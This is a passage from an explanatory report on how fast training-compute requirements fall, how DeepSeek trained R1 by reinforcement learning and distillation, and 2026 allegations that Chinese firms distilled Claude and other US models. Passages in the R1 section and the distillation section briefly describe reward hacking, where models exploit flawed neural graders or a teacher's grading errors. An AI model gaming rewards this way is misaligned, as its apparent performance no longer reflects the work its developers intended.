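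Each line is based on only two to eight record-setting models. Seven of the twelve lines give between 9× and 26× a year, but the line for scores of 45 and above gives about 30,000×. It begins in February 2025 with xAI's Grok 3, which took a very large amount of compute. Claude 3.7 Sonnet reached the threshold about a week later with an estimated tenth as much, roughly, but algorithms did not improve tenfold in that week. Even without Grok 3, this line gives more than 3,000× a year. Leaving the whole line out reduces the weighted mean from 57× to about 25×. The median is a better summary because the 60× in the title depends heavily on this one threshold.

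One critic suspected that Grok 3 and Llama 3.1 405B, both inefficient models, accounted for the whole result. When Scher reran the analysis without them, the weighted mean fell to 44× and the median stayed at 16×, and the critic withdrew the claim. Scher also checked the trend against two models from Alibaba. Qwen2.5-72B took about 8.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, and seven and a half months later Qwen3-30B-A3B outperformed it with 7.8 × 10²³ FLOP. The compute needed fell 11-fold in that time, or about 47× a year.

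Two other objections were stronger, and Scher accepted both as important limitations. Developers increasingly train their models for the kinds of task in popular benchmarks, and test questions leak into training data over time. Both raise newer models' scores more than their real ability, so a new model that matches an old one on the index may still be worse in practice.

Scher was less worried about inference compute. Reasoning models write thousands of extra tokens before answering, so they need less training for the same score but cost more to run. Qwen3-30B-A3B wrote about 60 million tokens to complete the index, seven times as many as Qwen2.5-72B. Scher replied that reasoning is a form of algorithmic progress, and that running costs are small compared with the budgets of people who might misuse a model. He cited research in which a language model developed working cyberattacks for about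 $24 each. His argument is good when the concern is a single dangerous act, but weaker for a country or company that wants to use a model widely, because it would need chips for all those extra tokens.

The compute data also lack many of the closed American models. Scher pointed out that OpenAI's o1 would have reached Grok 3's level first, plausibly with less compute, which would have made that line less steep. The same critic expected these gaps to bias the estimate downwards more often than upwards. Scher also left out post-training compute, which he believes is under 10% of pretraining compute for the vast majority of the models, though not for Grok 4.

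Taking the older research into account, MIRI forecast a 20-fold fall in the compute needed over the following year, with an 80% interval of 2× to 200×. Scher applied this forecast to DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, which scored 65.9 in September 2025 after 3.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP of training. He predicted that a year later a score of 65 would take as little as about 1.9 × 10²³ FLOP. His critic, who disagreed more with his method than with his number, predicted 3 × 10²³, a 13-fold fall, and warned that the index would overstate the real progress.

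In a 2026 review, Anson Ho estimates that the compute needed falls 10× a year, with an 80% interval of 2× to 50×. Unlike most of the earlier figures, his is meant to cover all training compute, including post-training. He calls the evidence "pretty shoddy" and the number a guess that could change from day to day. As one check, he compares GPT-3, from 2020, with gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight model from OpenAI that took about as much compute in 2025 but scores far higher on MMLU. That comparison gives 2× to 5× a year. For catch-up on benchmarks, around 10× to 20× a year seems the most reasonable reading of these estimates. Progress in real usefulness is probably slower, but nobody has measured by how much.

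### From a yearly rate to a catch-up time

Suppose a leader reaches some capability with compute *F*, and a trailing developer can put only *F*/*k* into its largest training run. If the requirement falls by a factor of *g* each year, then after *t* years the same capability takes *F*/*g*ᵗ. The trailing developer can reach it when the requirement has fallen to what it can afford:

F / gᵗ = F / k

gᵗ = k

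t = ln k / ln g

| Yearly gain *g* | Where the figure comes from | Time with a tenth of the compute | Time with a hundredth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2× | Bottom of Anson Ho's and MIRI's 80% intervals | 40 months | 80 months |
| 3× | Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues | 25 months | 50 months |
| 6× | Ho, Denain and colleagues | 15 months | 31 months |
| 10× | Anson Ho's best guess | 12 months | 24 months |
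| 20× | MIRI's forecast | 9 months | 18 months |
| 60× | MIRI's weighted mean | 7 months | 13 months |

The delay grows with the logarithm of the compute gap, so cutting a developer's compute from a tenth of the leader's to a hundredth only doubles it. Uncertainty about *g* matters more, since Anson Ho's interval alone gives delays of 7 to 40 months for a developer with a tenth of the leader's compute.

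The ratio *k* compares training runs, not national chip stocks. A developer with few chips can narrow the gap for one run by using a larger share of its chips on that run or by training for longer.

The formula assumes that *g* is the same at all times, capability levels and scales of compute. It also assumes that the trailing developer can use the best methods as soon as anyone can. A developer that learns of them six months late catches up about six months later. The training run adds further time.

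The formula holds the trailing developer's compute fixed. If its compute grows by a factor of *c* each year, *g* × *c* replaces *g*. Training compute for notable models has grown by about 4.1× a year. With a yearly gain of 3×, a developer that starts with a tenth of the original compute and increases it at that rate would need 11 months instead of 25.

### Gains that need large amounts of compute

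If compute requirements had fallen 10× a year, DeepSeek-V3 would be about a million times as efficient as OpenAI's GPT-2, which came out almost six years earlier. Anson Ho finds this hard to believe, since both models are transformers and the changes between them look fairly modest. One possible explanation is that a few methods save much more compute in large training runs than in small ones, so some of the measured progress came from making the runs bigger.

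In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) trained small models with and without the main improvements of the past decade to measure how much compute they save. They started from the LSTM, an older design that reads text one token at a time and keeps what it has read in a fixed-size memory. Switching to a modern transformer cut the compute needed by only 7.9× at the smallest scale. Adding published estimates for mixture of experts, better data and better tokenizers (the software that cuts text into tokens) brought the total to about 76×. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues had estimated 22,000× for the same period.

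But the transformer's advantage over the LSTM grew with compute. It was 7.9× at one level of prediction error and 29× at a lower one. Most of the other changes saved about the same at every scale. Gundlach and colleagues extended the curves to 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, their figure for a typical notable model in 2023, and broke down the saving there:

- The switch from LSTMs to early transformers saved 352×.
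- Better balance between model size and data saved another 3.7×. In 2020 OpenAI researchers had recommended spending most extra compute on bigger models. In 2022 a team at DeepMind showed that developers should increase parameters and training tokens equally.
- Everything else in their calculation saved about 2.6×.

The total is 3,360×, or 2.1× a year. On this account, most of the apparent progress since 2017 came from using more compute on a design that already existed. The rate also depends on the baseline. An unchanging mixture-of-experts transformer seems to gain 63% a year against LSTMs, only because developers train it with more compute each year, while its advantage over an ordinary transformer stays constant at twofold.

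The experiments were very small, with LSTM runs below 10¹⁷ FLOP, so the 2023 figures extrapolate over about five orders of magnitude, and the results are sensitive to small errors in the slopes. The paper also leaves out reasoning and other post-training methods. It gives a good reason to doubt that one yearly rate applies at every scale, but its own rate of 2.1× is no more certain than the others.

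If the argument is right, very small developers lose the most. At 10¹⁶ FLOP, Gundlach and colleagues estimate that algorithms have improved by only about 20× in a decade, less than hardware has. A developer like DeepSeek, which trained V3 with more than 10²⁴ FLOP, is far above the range where transformers lose their advantage, but it could still miss out on a future method that only works in much larger runs. Estimates that assume a constant rate of progress should also be less reliable for a developer with a hundredth of the compute than for one with a tenth, because some of the methods help less at smaller scales.

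Finding some methods also requires large experiments. *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* (Josephson, 2025) describes tests on a GPT-2-style model with 165 million parameters. Three improvements that work at any size together reduced the training compute needed by a factor of 3.5. Multi-query attention, which reduces the memory needed for earlier tokens, saved no training compute, though it became important in large models where memory was short. A developer that could only run small experiments might have discarded it. Josephson also counts DeepSeek-V3's most important innovations among the methods whose benefits depend on scale, and concludes that chip controls slow the discovery of such methods but don't stop progress.

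Tom Davidson, who studies how AI might speed up AI research, objects that researchers can extrapolate from small experiments, and that progress has not slowed even though few developers can afford frontier runs. Josephson replies that a "small" experiment at a leading company now uses dozens or hundreds of H100s. A well-funded Chinese developer could obtain even hundreds, so the size of these experiments is a problem mainly for universities, start-ups and countries with almost no chips.

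### How much of the progress is better data

Better data may also explain much of the progress. *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (Beren Millidge, 2025) argues that "algorithmic progress" is a misleading name for the gains that remain after accounting for compute. Developers have moved from raw web pages to heavily filtered text, and increasingly to text that other models write for training. But Millidge sees signs that algorithms have begun to contribute more, including reinforcement learning and DeepSeek's compressed attention.

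In September 2026 the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel and J. Han published *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, an experiment comparing the gains from newer training data and newer model recipes. For each year from 2019 to 2025, they took one published model recipe and one public collection of training text. They trained small models with every combination and tested them on ten fairly easy benchmarks. With 10¹⁹ FLOP, switching from 2019's data to 2025's helped as much as using 12 times the compute, and switching recipes helped as much as using 3.7 times the compute.

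Used together, the 2025 recipe and data gave a gain of 1.57× a year, or about 15× over the six years. That is well below the 44× expected from multiplying the separate gains of 12× and 3.7×, so the two kinds of improvement seem to overlap. The annual gain is also much smaller than 3×. Patel and Han say their figure may be low because small models benefit little from methods designed for large ones, easy benchmarks miss gains in coding and problem solving, and the text collections were mostly different selections from the same web crawl. However, filtering may help large models less, since they can learn from more of the mediocre text. The experiment is good evidence that data improvements have been important in small models, but the 12 to 3.7 ratio may not hold at the frontier.

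Patel and Han did not test training on text written by stronger models, which could save a trailing developer much more compute. Anson Ho cites DistilBERT, a distilled version of Google's language model BERT that kept 97% of BERT's performance with 3% of its training compute. The 3% excludes the compute used to train BERT. Estimates of catch-up progress usually leave out such compute too, so they can show a large efficiency gain when part of the work has moved to another company's model.

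Ho, Denain and colleagues tried to remove the effect of distillation by excluding distilled models. Including them changed the yearly gain only from 6× to 5×, which suggests that distillation is not the main explanation for the gain. But developers often do not disclose whether they distilled a model, so the main analysis probably still included some distilled models. Scher sees no reason to exclude them, because later developers can normally use existing models. He adds that these developers might lose access, as OpenAI's staff reportedly did when Anthropic cut them off from Claude. A trailing developer that loses access to stronger models should therefore progress more slowly than Scher's estimate of 16× to 60×, though nobody has estimated how much more slowly.

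### Why the leaders stay ahead

The leaders can use most of these improvements too. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) describes two effects of greater efficiency, adapting a distinction Tucker and colleagues (2020) drew for training data. The *access effect* is that a given level of performance costs less, so more developers can reach it. The *performance effect* is that a given budget buys better performance, including for the developer with the largest budget. By the time a smaller developer can afford to train a model as good as last year's best, the leader has usually trained a better one.

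The equation from Ho, Denain and colleagues gives a rough estimate of the resulting gap. With the same methods and a tenth of the compute, a developer falls short of the leader by *a* × ln 10, or 0.168 × 2.3 ≈ 0.39 units of capability. Better methods raise both developers' *b* equally, so they don't change this difference. Frontier capability has risen by about 0.55 units a year, so the trailing developer would be 0.39 / 0.55 years behind, or about eight months. A year later, it would still be eight months behind if its compute had grown as fast as the leader's. The values of *a* from the separate Llama families give a lag of six to ten months.

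This is shorter than the 15 months in the table for the same 6× gain because here the trailing developer's compute grows. It is consistent with Chan's estimate that the best Chinese models are several months or more behind. However, the ratio of training compute between the leading American and Chinese developers is unknown, and these developers do not use identical methods.

Pilz and colleagues expect the gap between leading developers and the rest to widen when the leaders increase their spending faster, as they have in the past. It should narrow if performance approaches a ceiling. Programs that read handwritten digits passed 99% accuracy in the early 2000s, so further efficiency gains could do little for the leaders but still helped everyone else. A halt would impose a similar ceiling on the states that observed it.

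Leaders can also keep their improvements secret. OpenAI described GPT-2's design and training in detail in 2019 but published almost nothing comparable about GPT-4 in 2023. Pilz and colleagues wrote that methods from the leading companies now spread mainly when employees change jobs, information leaks or someone else makes the same discovery.

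## DeepSeek-R1: reasoning by reinforcement learning and its transfer to small models

OpenAI released o1, its first reasoning model, in September 2024 but did not publish the training method. Four months later DeepSeek released R1, which roughly matched o1 in mathematics and competitive programming, and published the weights along with a paper describing the training method, *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). Nature published a peer-reviewed version in September 2025, and its supplement, *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (2025), adds the costs, the training data and experiments on smaller models.

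### Rewards that a computer can check

DeepSeek first trained an experimental model, R1-Zero, from V3's base model. The company skipped the usual fine-tuning on worked examples because its researchers suspected that human examples would restrict the strategies the model tried. R1-Zero learned only by attempting problems that software could mark.

The reward gave equal weight to accuracy and format. To judge accuracy, the software compared the final answer with the known one in mathematics, giving 1 or 0, and ran the code against a set of tests in programming. The format part rewarded the model for putting its working and its answer between the right tags. DeepSeek's collection of checkable questions included about 26,000 in mathematics, 17,000 in programming, 22,000 in science and 15,000 in logic. DeepSeek left out mathematical proofs because their correctness is hard to determine. It chose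 not to use a neural network to score answers to the reasoning problems because, in long training runs, models tend to find answers that such a network wrongly scores highly, a problem known as reward hacking.

The learning algorithm was group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which DeepSeek's researchers had introduced in 2024. For each question the model writes a group of *G* attempts, 16 in this case, and the software gives them rewards *r*₁ to *r*_G. The advantage of attempt *i* measures how much better it did than the rest of its group:

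Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean(r₁, …, r_G)) / std(r₁, …, r_G)

The algorithm makes attempts with a positive advantage more probable and those with a negative advantage less probable. Suppose 4 of 16 attempts are correct, and ignore the marks for format. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation 0.43, so each correct attempt has an advantage of +1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. If only one attempt is correct, its advantage is +3.87, so a rare success has a large effect. If all 16 are wrong, they all get the same mark and the model learns nothing from the question.

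For each attempt, the full objective that GRPO maximises is:

min(ρᵢAᵢ, clip(ρᵢ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε)Aᵢ) − β × D_KL

Here ρᵢ is the probability of the attempt under the current model divided by its probability under the slightly older version that generated it. The clip term removes the incentive to move this ratio far from 1 in a single update. D_KL measures how far the model has drifted from a reference copy, which DeepSeek replaced every 400 steps. β sets how strongly that drift is penalized.

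The standard alternative, proximal policy optimisation, trains a second network, usually about as large as the model itself, to predict the expected reward. GRPO uses the group's average reward instead. When DeepSeek compared the two on a 16-billion-parameter model, proximal policy optimisation came close to GRPO after careful tuning, so GRPO's benefit is mostly that it needs less memory and computation.

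R1-Zero trained for 10,400 steps, with 32 questions per step, and made about 5.3 million attempts in total. Its score on AIME 2024, an American mathematics competition for high-school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, compared with 37.8% for the average human competitor. The model's working became much longer, and words such as "wait", "mistake" and "check" became five to seven times as frequent. Nobody had trained it to reconsider its steps, but it presumably reached the right answer more often when it did. Some of the late improvement came after DeepSeek doubled the maximum length of an attempt to 65,536 tokens, when both the score and the length of the working jumped.

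Writing out its reasoning takes R1 inference compute. On a set of problems from 2024 mathematics competitions, the finished R1 solved 61.8% and wrote an average of 8,793 tokens of reasoning per problem. GPT-4o solved 24.7% with an average of 711 tokens.

The method also needs a good base model. DeepSeek first tried it on models with 7 billion and 16 billion parameters, but neither improved meaningfully on AIME, and both began to repeat themselves as their answers got longer. Models with 32 billion, 230 billion and 671 billion parameters improved substantially. DeepSeek adds that V3's pretraining data contained a lot of mathematics and code, including written-out reasoning, so the base model could already produce plausible solutions for reinforcement learning to select from. This fits the advantage formula, under which a model learns nothing from a question it never gets right.

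### From R1-Zero to R1

R1-Zero was hard to read, switched between English and Chinese, and was poor at ordinary conversation. DeepSeek trained R1 in four stages to fix this:

1. It fine-tuned V3's base model on several thousand reasoning traces. R1-Zero had written the originals, and DeepSeek kept the correct, readable ones and had human annotators and V3 rework them into a more conversational style.
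2. It repeated the reinforcement learning, with an extra reward for reasoning in one language.
3. It had the stage 2 model answer a large set of reasoning questions several times each and kept about 600,000 correct answers. It added about 200,000 examples of writing, translation, factual questions and other tasks, partly from V3's own fine-tuning data. It then went back to V3's base model and fine-tuned that on all 800,000.
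4. It ran a further 1,700 steps of reinforcement learning on a mixture of checkable and general tasks. Neural networks marked helpfulness and safety, but only in the last 400 steps, because reward hacking set in when DeepSeek used them for longer.

| | AIME 2024 | Codeforces rating (competitive programming) | AlpacaEval 2.0 (quality of general answers) |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Zero | 77.9% | 1,444 | 24.7% |
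| After stage 1 | 59.0% | 1,534 | 50.1% |
| After stage 2 | 74.0% | 1,687 | 55.8% |
| After stage 3 | 78.1% | 1,746 | 62.1% |
| R1 (after stage 4) | 79.8% | 2,029 | 87.6% |

Stage 3 was a kind of distillation, since a fresh copy of the base model learned from text that another model had written. The new model was slightly better at mathematics than the stage 2 model that had produced its reasoning examples, probably because DeepSeek had discarded the wrong answers. A student model can therefore slightly outperform its teacher when software can filter the teacher's work, although such filtering is hard for essays or legal advice.

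R1 scored 79.8% on AIME 2024 against 79.2% for o1, and its Codeforces rating was 2,029 against 2,061. On AIME 2025, which took place after R1's training, it scored 75% against o1's 80%. It also trailed o1 on the graduate-level science questions of GPQA Diamond (71.5% to 75.7%) and the short factual questions of SimpleQA (30.1% to 47.0%). V3 had scored 24.9% on SimpleQA, so the extra training added little to the model's factual knowledge. DeepSeek tested R1 itself and took o1's results from OpenAI's reports.

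DeepSeek puts the cost of this training at $294,000, again assuming $2 per GPU-hour on H800s. R1-Zero took 101,000 GPU-hours, creating the fine-tuning data took 5,000, and R1 itself took 41,000. The total of 147,000 is about 5% of what V3's training run took. But R1 could not have existed without V3, so a fairer figure for the final runs behind R1 is $5.9 million, which includes V3's training. That still leaves out preliminary experiments on a 30-billion-parameter model and two approaches that DeepSeek tried and dropped. One rewarded individual steps of the reasoning, and the other searched through possible solutions as a chess program searches through moves.

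Reinforcement learning was therefore cheap to add for a company that already had a strong base model and questions with checkable answers. It helped less where answers took long to check. R1 fixed 49.2% of the bugs in SWE-bench Verified, compared with V3's 42.0%, and DeepSeek blamed the modest gain on how long it takes to test each attempted fix.

### How distillation works

Geoffrey Hinton, Oriol Vinyals and Jeff Dean set out the classic form of distillation in 2015. A language model finishes its calculation for each position with a score *z* for every token in its vocabulary, and then converts the scores into probabilities:

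pᵢ = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

*T* is a setting called temperature. At *T* = 1 the formula gives the model's ordinary probabilities, and a higher *T* makes them more even, so the less likely tokens count for more. Training adjusts the student to minimise:

L = −Σᵢ pᵢ(teacher) × ln pᵢ(student)

This loss is smallest when the student's probabilities equal the teacher's. Developers often add the ordinary loss for predicting the correct answer. Suppose the teacher, asked for the capital of Australia, gives Canberra 90%, Sydney 8% and Paris almost nothing. An ordinary training example would contain only the word Canberra, but from these probabilities the student also learns that Sydney is a much more reasonable mistake than Paris.

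A developer normally needs the teacher's weights to do this, because companies that sell access to a model mostly return text without the full probabilities. The simpler method is to collect the teacher's written answers and train the student to predict them token by token:

L = −Σₜ ln p_student(yₜ | question, y₁ … yₜ₋₁)

Each token *y* in the answer is one draw from the teacher's probabilities, so with enough text this approaches the classic method at *T* = 1. Training on reasoning traces uses the same formula, but the text also includes the working, which shows the student how to reach an answer and gives it thousands of tokens to learn from instead of a few. The teacher's owner can prevent such training by hiding the traces, as OpenAI did with o1.

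A teacher can also score or compare several answers written by the student, and the developer then uses the results as rewards or to select training examples. DeepSeek used this method to train the network that scored R1's answers for helpfulness, with 66,000 pairs of answers that V3 had compared. The student does not have to copy the teacher's wording, and it could in principle become better than the teacher, since judging an answer is often easier than writing one. But it can also learn to exploit the teacher's grading errors.

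On-policy distillation combines grading with the classic method. The student writes its own attempt, and the teacher reads it and gives its probabilities for the next token at every position. *Diagnosing On-Policy Self-Distillation for Reasoning Language Models* (2026) writes the loss as an average over questions and attempts:

L = E[(1/N) × Σᵢ D(teacherᵢ, studentᵢ)]

*N* is the number of tokens in the attempt, and *D* measures the difference between the two sets of probabilities at position *i*. A student trained only on the teacher's text never encounters the situations its own mistakes lead to, so it doesn't learn to recover from them. On-policy distillation corrects the student in those situations and gives feedback on every token, whereas R1-Zero got one mark for a whole attempt. According to *Rethinking On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models* (2026), the most common version,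 which also needs the least compute, compares only the probabilities of the token the student chose.

The teacher must supply probabilities for text that the student wrote, so the developer usually needs the teacher's weights. *A Survey of On-Policy Distillation for Large Language Models* (2026) describes a substitute for developers who have no suitable stronger teacher. One copy of the model is given extra information, such as a demonstration or feedback on the student's attempt, and acts as teacher to a copy without it. The developer needs no outside model but must still obtain the extra information.

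### Distilling R1 into Qwen and Llama

DeepSeek fine-tuned six open-weight models with 1.5 billion to 70 billion parameters, from Alibaba's Qwen and Meta's Llama families, on the 800,000 examples from stage 3. It did not use reinforcement learning on these students. For comparison, DeepSeek also trained the base model Qwen2.5-32B directly by reinforcement learning for over 10,000 steps, much as it had trained R1-Zero.

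| | AIME 2024 | MATH-500 | GPQA Diamond | LiveCodeBench (programming) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B, direct reinforcement learning | 47.0% | 91.6% | 55.0% | 40.2% |
| Qwen2.5-32B, distilled from R1's data | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% | 57.2% |
| R1 | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% | 65.9% |

Distillation won on all four tests, and by 26 percentage points on AIME. It was probably also cheaper. DeepSeek does not report the cost of either run, but it does report that the examples averaged 5,355 tokens, which makes 4.3 billion tokens in total, and that the students went through them two or three times. By the rule of thumb for pretraining, this comes to:

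6 × 32 billion parameters × 8.6 to 12.9 billion tokens ≈ 1.7 to 2.5 × 10²¹ FLOP

That is less than a thousandth of V3's training compute. At the H100 speed assumed for the hypothetical run at the start, it would take about 1,200 to 1,700 chip-hours, or roughly $3,000 at $2 an hour. The direct run involved more than 5 million attempts. If those were as long as the distillation examples, generating them and training on them took about 7 × 10²¹ FLOP, three or four times as much. The difference in chip-hours was probably larger, because chips usually run well below their peak speed when they generate text.

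One reason for the difference is that distillation gives the student more guidance. A reasoning trace provides a correct next token at thousands of positions, while reinforcement learning provides one score at the end, which doesn't show which steps mattered. A 32-billion-parameter model also succeeds less often at the start of training than V3's base model did, so it has fewer good attempts to learn from.

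The comparison favours followers because it leaves out the compute used to train the teacher. The final runs for V3 and R1 took 2.9 million GPU-hours together, well over a thousand times what fine-tuning the 32B student would take. Anyone who trains on the teacher's outputs benefits from DeepSeek's exploration without having to repeat it.

The experiment is limited evidence because DeepSeek applied reinforcement learning directly to a model of this size only once, using only mathematics, code and science questions. A better recipe might get more out of the same base model. However, a preview of QwQ-32B, Alibaba's own reasoning model, scored about the same (50.0% on AIME), which suggests that DeepSeek's run was not unusually bad for the time. The distilled models' published scores are also for distillation alone, and DeepSeek expected that adding reinforcement learning could improve them substantially.

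The students were also weaker outside mathematics than their mathematics scores suggest. DeepSeek drew attention to its 1.5-billion-parameter student, which scored 28.9% on AIME, ahead of Claude 3.5 Sonnet's 16.0%. But it scored only 33.8% on GPQA Diamond, where Claude scored 65.0%, and 16.9% on LiveCodeBench, where Claude scored 38.9%. The larger students did better, but the 32-billion-parameter one was still behind R1 on every test in the table. DeepSeek concluded that distillation is economical and effective, but that going beyond the limits of human intelligence may still require stronger base models and larger-scale reinforcement learning.

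### What students fail to inherit

Two years earlier, distillation had looked much less promising. In *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*, Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned open models of 1.5 to 13 billion parameters on up to 150 million tokens, mostly from ChatGPT conversations that users had posted online. Crowdworkers rated about 70% of the resulting models' answers as equal to or better than ChatGPT's, but the models did less well on automatic tests. On Natural Questions, a test of factual knowledge, the score of Meta's LLaMA 13B fell from 20% to 15% after this training, while ChatGPT scored 31%. The models had learned to write like ChatGPT, using lists about as often and sounding just as authoritative, and the crowdworkers often failed to notice that the contents were wrong.

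When Gudibande and colleagues instead trained the 13B model on about 6,000 question-and-answer pairs that ChatGPT had written in the style of Natural Questions, its score rose to 27%. They concluded that imitation works for a specific task that the training data cover well, but that matching ChatGPT more broadly would take a better base model or an enormous amount of data.

DeepSeek's students had both. Qwen2.5-32B was a far stronger base than the first LLaMA models, and the R1 data contained nearly 30 times as many tokens. Three-quarters of the examples were mathematics or code, mostly with verified answers, and DeepSeek tested the students mainly on those subjects. This looks like task-specific imitation on a very large scale, so the R1 result contradicts the 2023 paper less than it first appears to. The paper's warning about style is still relevant when someone judges a distilled model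 by how its answers read.

Later experiments have tried to separate what students learn from what they miss. *On-Policy Distillation Teaches New Skills but Not New Knowledge* (2026) used made-up operations on four-digit numbers, whose results a model has to memorize because it cannot calculate them. The student, Qwen3-4B, learned by on-policy distillation from a teacher that supplied these new facts. It went through the steps in perfect order but recalled most of the facts wrongly, for example writing 0135 instead of 8135. With a different measure of the gap between teacher and student, it learned the facts, but it then worked through expressions with nested brackets from left to right. Distillation from another teacher, using the first measure, corrected the order.

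The difference in how the two measures weight tokens may explain this result. The measure that passed on the facts weights each possible token by the teacher's probability, so it heavily penalizes the student for giving a low probability to a token that the teacher rates as likely. The other weights tokens by the student's own probability, so the right number hardly affects the calculation if the student gives it a very low probability. These are small models and artificial tasks, but R1's weak improvement on SimpleQA is consistent with the idea that this kind of training improves skills more than knowledge. A developer that relies on distilled reasoning would still need to train or download a base model that has learned many facts.

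The reasoning that small models learn through distillation may also carry over poorly to unfamiliar problems. *Probing to Refine* (2026) compared smaller distilled models with stronger ones such as Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro and found that distillation made existing weaknesses in generalisation worse. A student model that could solve a problem based on 5 − 2 = 3 would often fail on the reverse, 3 + 2 = 5. The paper attributes this to training students only to mimic fixed outputs. DeepSeek trained its Qwen and Llama students this way. The paper's proposed remedy adds reinforcement learning.

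*Where Did This Sentence Come From?* (2025) provides evidence for the opposite conclusion. It compared the probabilities that the teacher, the original student and the distilled student assigned to each step of the distilled student's reasoning. It attributed a step to the teacher if the step was much more probable under the teacher than under the original student. Such steps still appeared on problems the student had not seen in training, and they were correlated with correct answers. The students had therefore learned something they could reuse, although the correlation can't show how much of the improvement came from those steps.

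A stronger teacher does not always help a small student. *Beyond Imitation* (2026) cites earlier findings that small models can struggle with traces from stronger reasoners and that there can be a best teacher size for a given student. It measures this mismatch by showing a student part of a correct solution and checking how often the student can finish it. Raw traces also contain failed steps, and *From Solver Trajectories to Teaching Trajectories* (2026) found that students generally did better, and wrote shorter answers, when they trained on traces without them. Followers therefore have to select or rewrite the teacher's traces, but this is much less work than producing a teacher.

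### Whether R1 learned from OpenAI's models

Critics suspected that DeepSeek had trained R1 on the outputs of OpenAI's models, just as it had trained the Qwen students on R1's. In the Nature supplement, DeepSeek says that it pretrained V3's base model only on ordinary web pages and e-books, and did not deliberately add text written by OpenAI's models. However, some of the web pages contained many answers that OpenAI's models had generated, so the base model may have learned from them indirectly. DeepSeek also says that its own models generated the reasoning examples it used for R1.

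The dates support part of this. V3's pretraining data ended in July 2024 and o1 came out in September, so V3's base model could not have picked up o1's reasoning from the web. It could have picked up answers from older models such as GPT-4, but those answers are less useful for learning to reason at length.

DeepSeek also tested whether reinforcement learning works on a model that can't have seen any reasoning model's output. It trained Qwen2-Math-7B, which Alibaba had released in August 2024, for about 10,000 steps. The trained model scored 22.3% on AIME 2024, while Alibaba's post-trained version scored 7.9%. An outside researcher, relying on other evidence, told Gibney (2025), in *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper*, that it was now "fairly clear" that pure reinforcement learning could produce very high performance.

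This evidence makes it plausible that DeepSeek trained R1 as it claims, because the published method works without copied traces. It cannot prove that DeepSeek used no such traces, and 22.3% is far below R1-Zero's 77.9%. Nobody has measured how much the web pages written by OpenAI models contributed to R1's base model.

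## Distillation of Claude and other US models by Chinese companies

After earlier suspicions about R1, OpenAI and Anthropic formally accused a total of seven Chinese companies of distilling their models in 2026. Nearly all the public figures come from the records of Anthropic, which competes with these companies, and no outsider has verified its counts. *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models*, an October 2026 report from SCSP, a Washington think tank that wants to protect the American lead, also labels these counts as allegations.

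### The accusations of 2026

In a memo sent on 12 February to the US House committee on competition with China, OpenAI accused DeepSeek of "ongoing efforts to free-ride" on American models and of using new methods to hide those efforts, according to Taipei Times (2026). OpenAI linked some of the accounts involved to DeepSeek employees, The News reported.

Google Threat Intelligence Group published a broader warning on the same day. Its *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) describes frequent attempts by private companies and researchers around the world to copy the abilities of Gemini, Google's main model. One campaign used more than 100,000 prompts, apparently to reproduce Gemini's reasoning in languages other than English. Google says it noticed this campaign as it happened and kept the full reasoning hidden. It did not name a Chinese company or attribute the campaign to any country.

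Anthropic was the first to publish counts by company. On 23 February, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) alleged that DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, another Chinese developer, had made over 16 million exchanges (each a request and the model's answer) with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Anthropic said it had "high confidence" in these attributions, based on internet addresses, details attached to the requests and, in some cases, information from other companies. It detected MiniMax's campaign while MiniMax was still collecting data for an unreleased model. When Anthropic released a new model during the campaign, MiniMax switched nearly half of its traffic to it within 24 hours.

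In a memo to government departments on 23 April, White House science adviser Michael Kratsios accused foreign entities based mainly in China of distilling American models on an industrial scale. Defense One (2026) pointed out that the memo named no companies. According to Asia Times, Kratsios also wrote that models made this way "do not replicate the full performance of the original".

Anthropic accused Alibaba of a larger campaign in a letter to two senators dated 10 June. According to Euronext, Anthropic counted more than 28.8 million exchanges through almost 25,000 fraudulent accounts in just over six weeks.

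The largest figures come from Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), released in September. It describes campaigns by seven Chinese companies since February and gives counts of exchanges for five of them. Hindustan Times puts the total at more than 180 million exchanges in five months, and the separate counts add up to about 190 million. The table lists all of Anthropic's counts, which are minimums.

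| Company | Disclosed | Period covered | Exchanges | What the company wanted, according to Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | February | Not given | 150,000 | Reasoning, grading, safe answers to politically sensitive questions |
| Moonshot AI | February | Not given | 3.4 million | Coding, tool use, data analysis, computer vision |
| MiniMax | February | Not given | 13 million | Agentic coding, tool use |
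| Alibaba | June | 22 April to 5 June | 28.8 million | Agentic reasoning, software engineering, long tasks |
| Alibaba | September | May to July | 151 million | Reasoning traces, software engineering, long tasks |
| Moonshot AI | September | May to July | 23 million | Reasoning traces |
| DeepSeek | September | 14 days in July | 12.1 million | Reasoning traces |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | September | 17 days in June and July | 3.4 million | Reasoning traces, grading and cleaning of training data |
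| Xiaomi | September | 20 days in March and April | 400,000 | Improved coding sessions, grading |

Alibaba's two periods overlap, so adding their counts would include some exchanges twice. If the June count was complete, more than 120 million of Alibaba's exchanges took place in the eight weeks after 5 June. Either Alibaba greatly increased its use of Claude after that date, or Anthropic later traced more of the earlier traffic to Alibaba. DeepSeek's count rose 80-fold between disclosures, although the second covers only two weeks. Better detection could also explain some of that rise.

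The companies reached Claude, which Anthropic doesn't offer in China, mainly through resellers and large numbers of fraudulent accounts.

Anthropic alleges that Alibaba used Claude's reasoning to train Qwen 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7, though Anthropic's records show what customers requested and not normally what they did with the answers. Anthropic may have had some direct evidence about training, since it says that SenseTime, another of the seven companies, had Claude write its distillation software and monitor its training runs.

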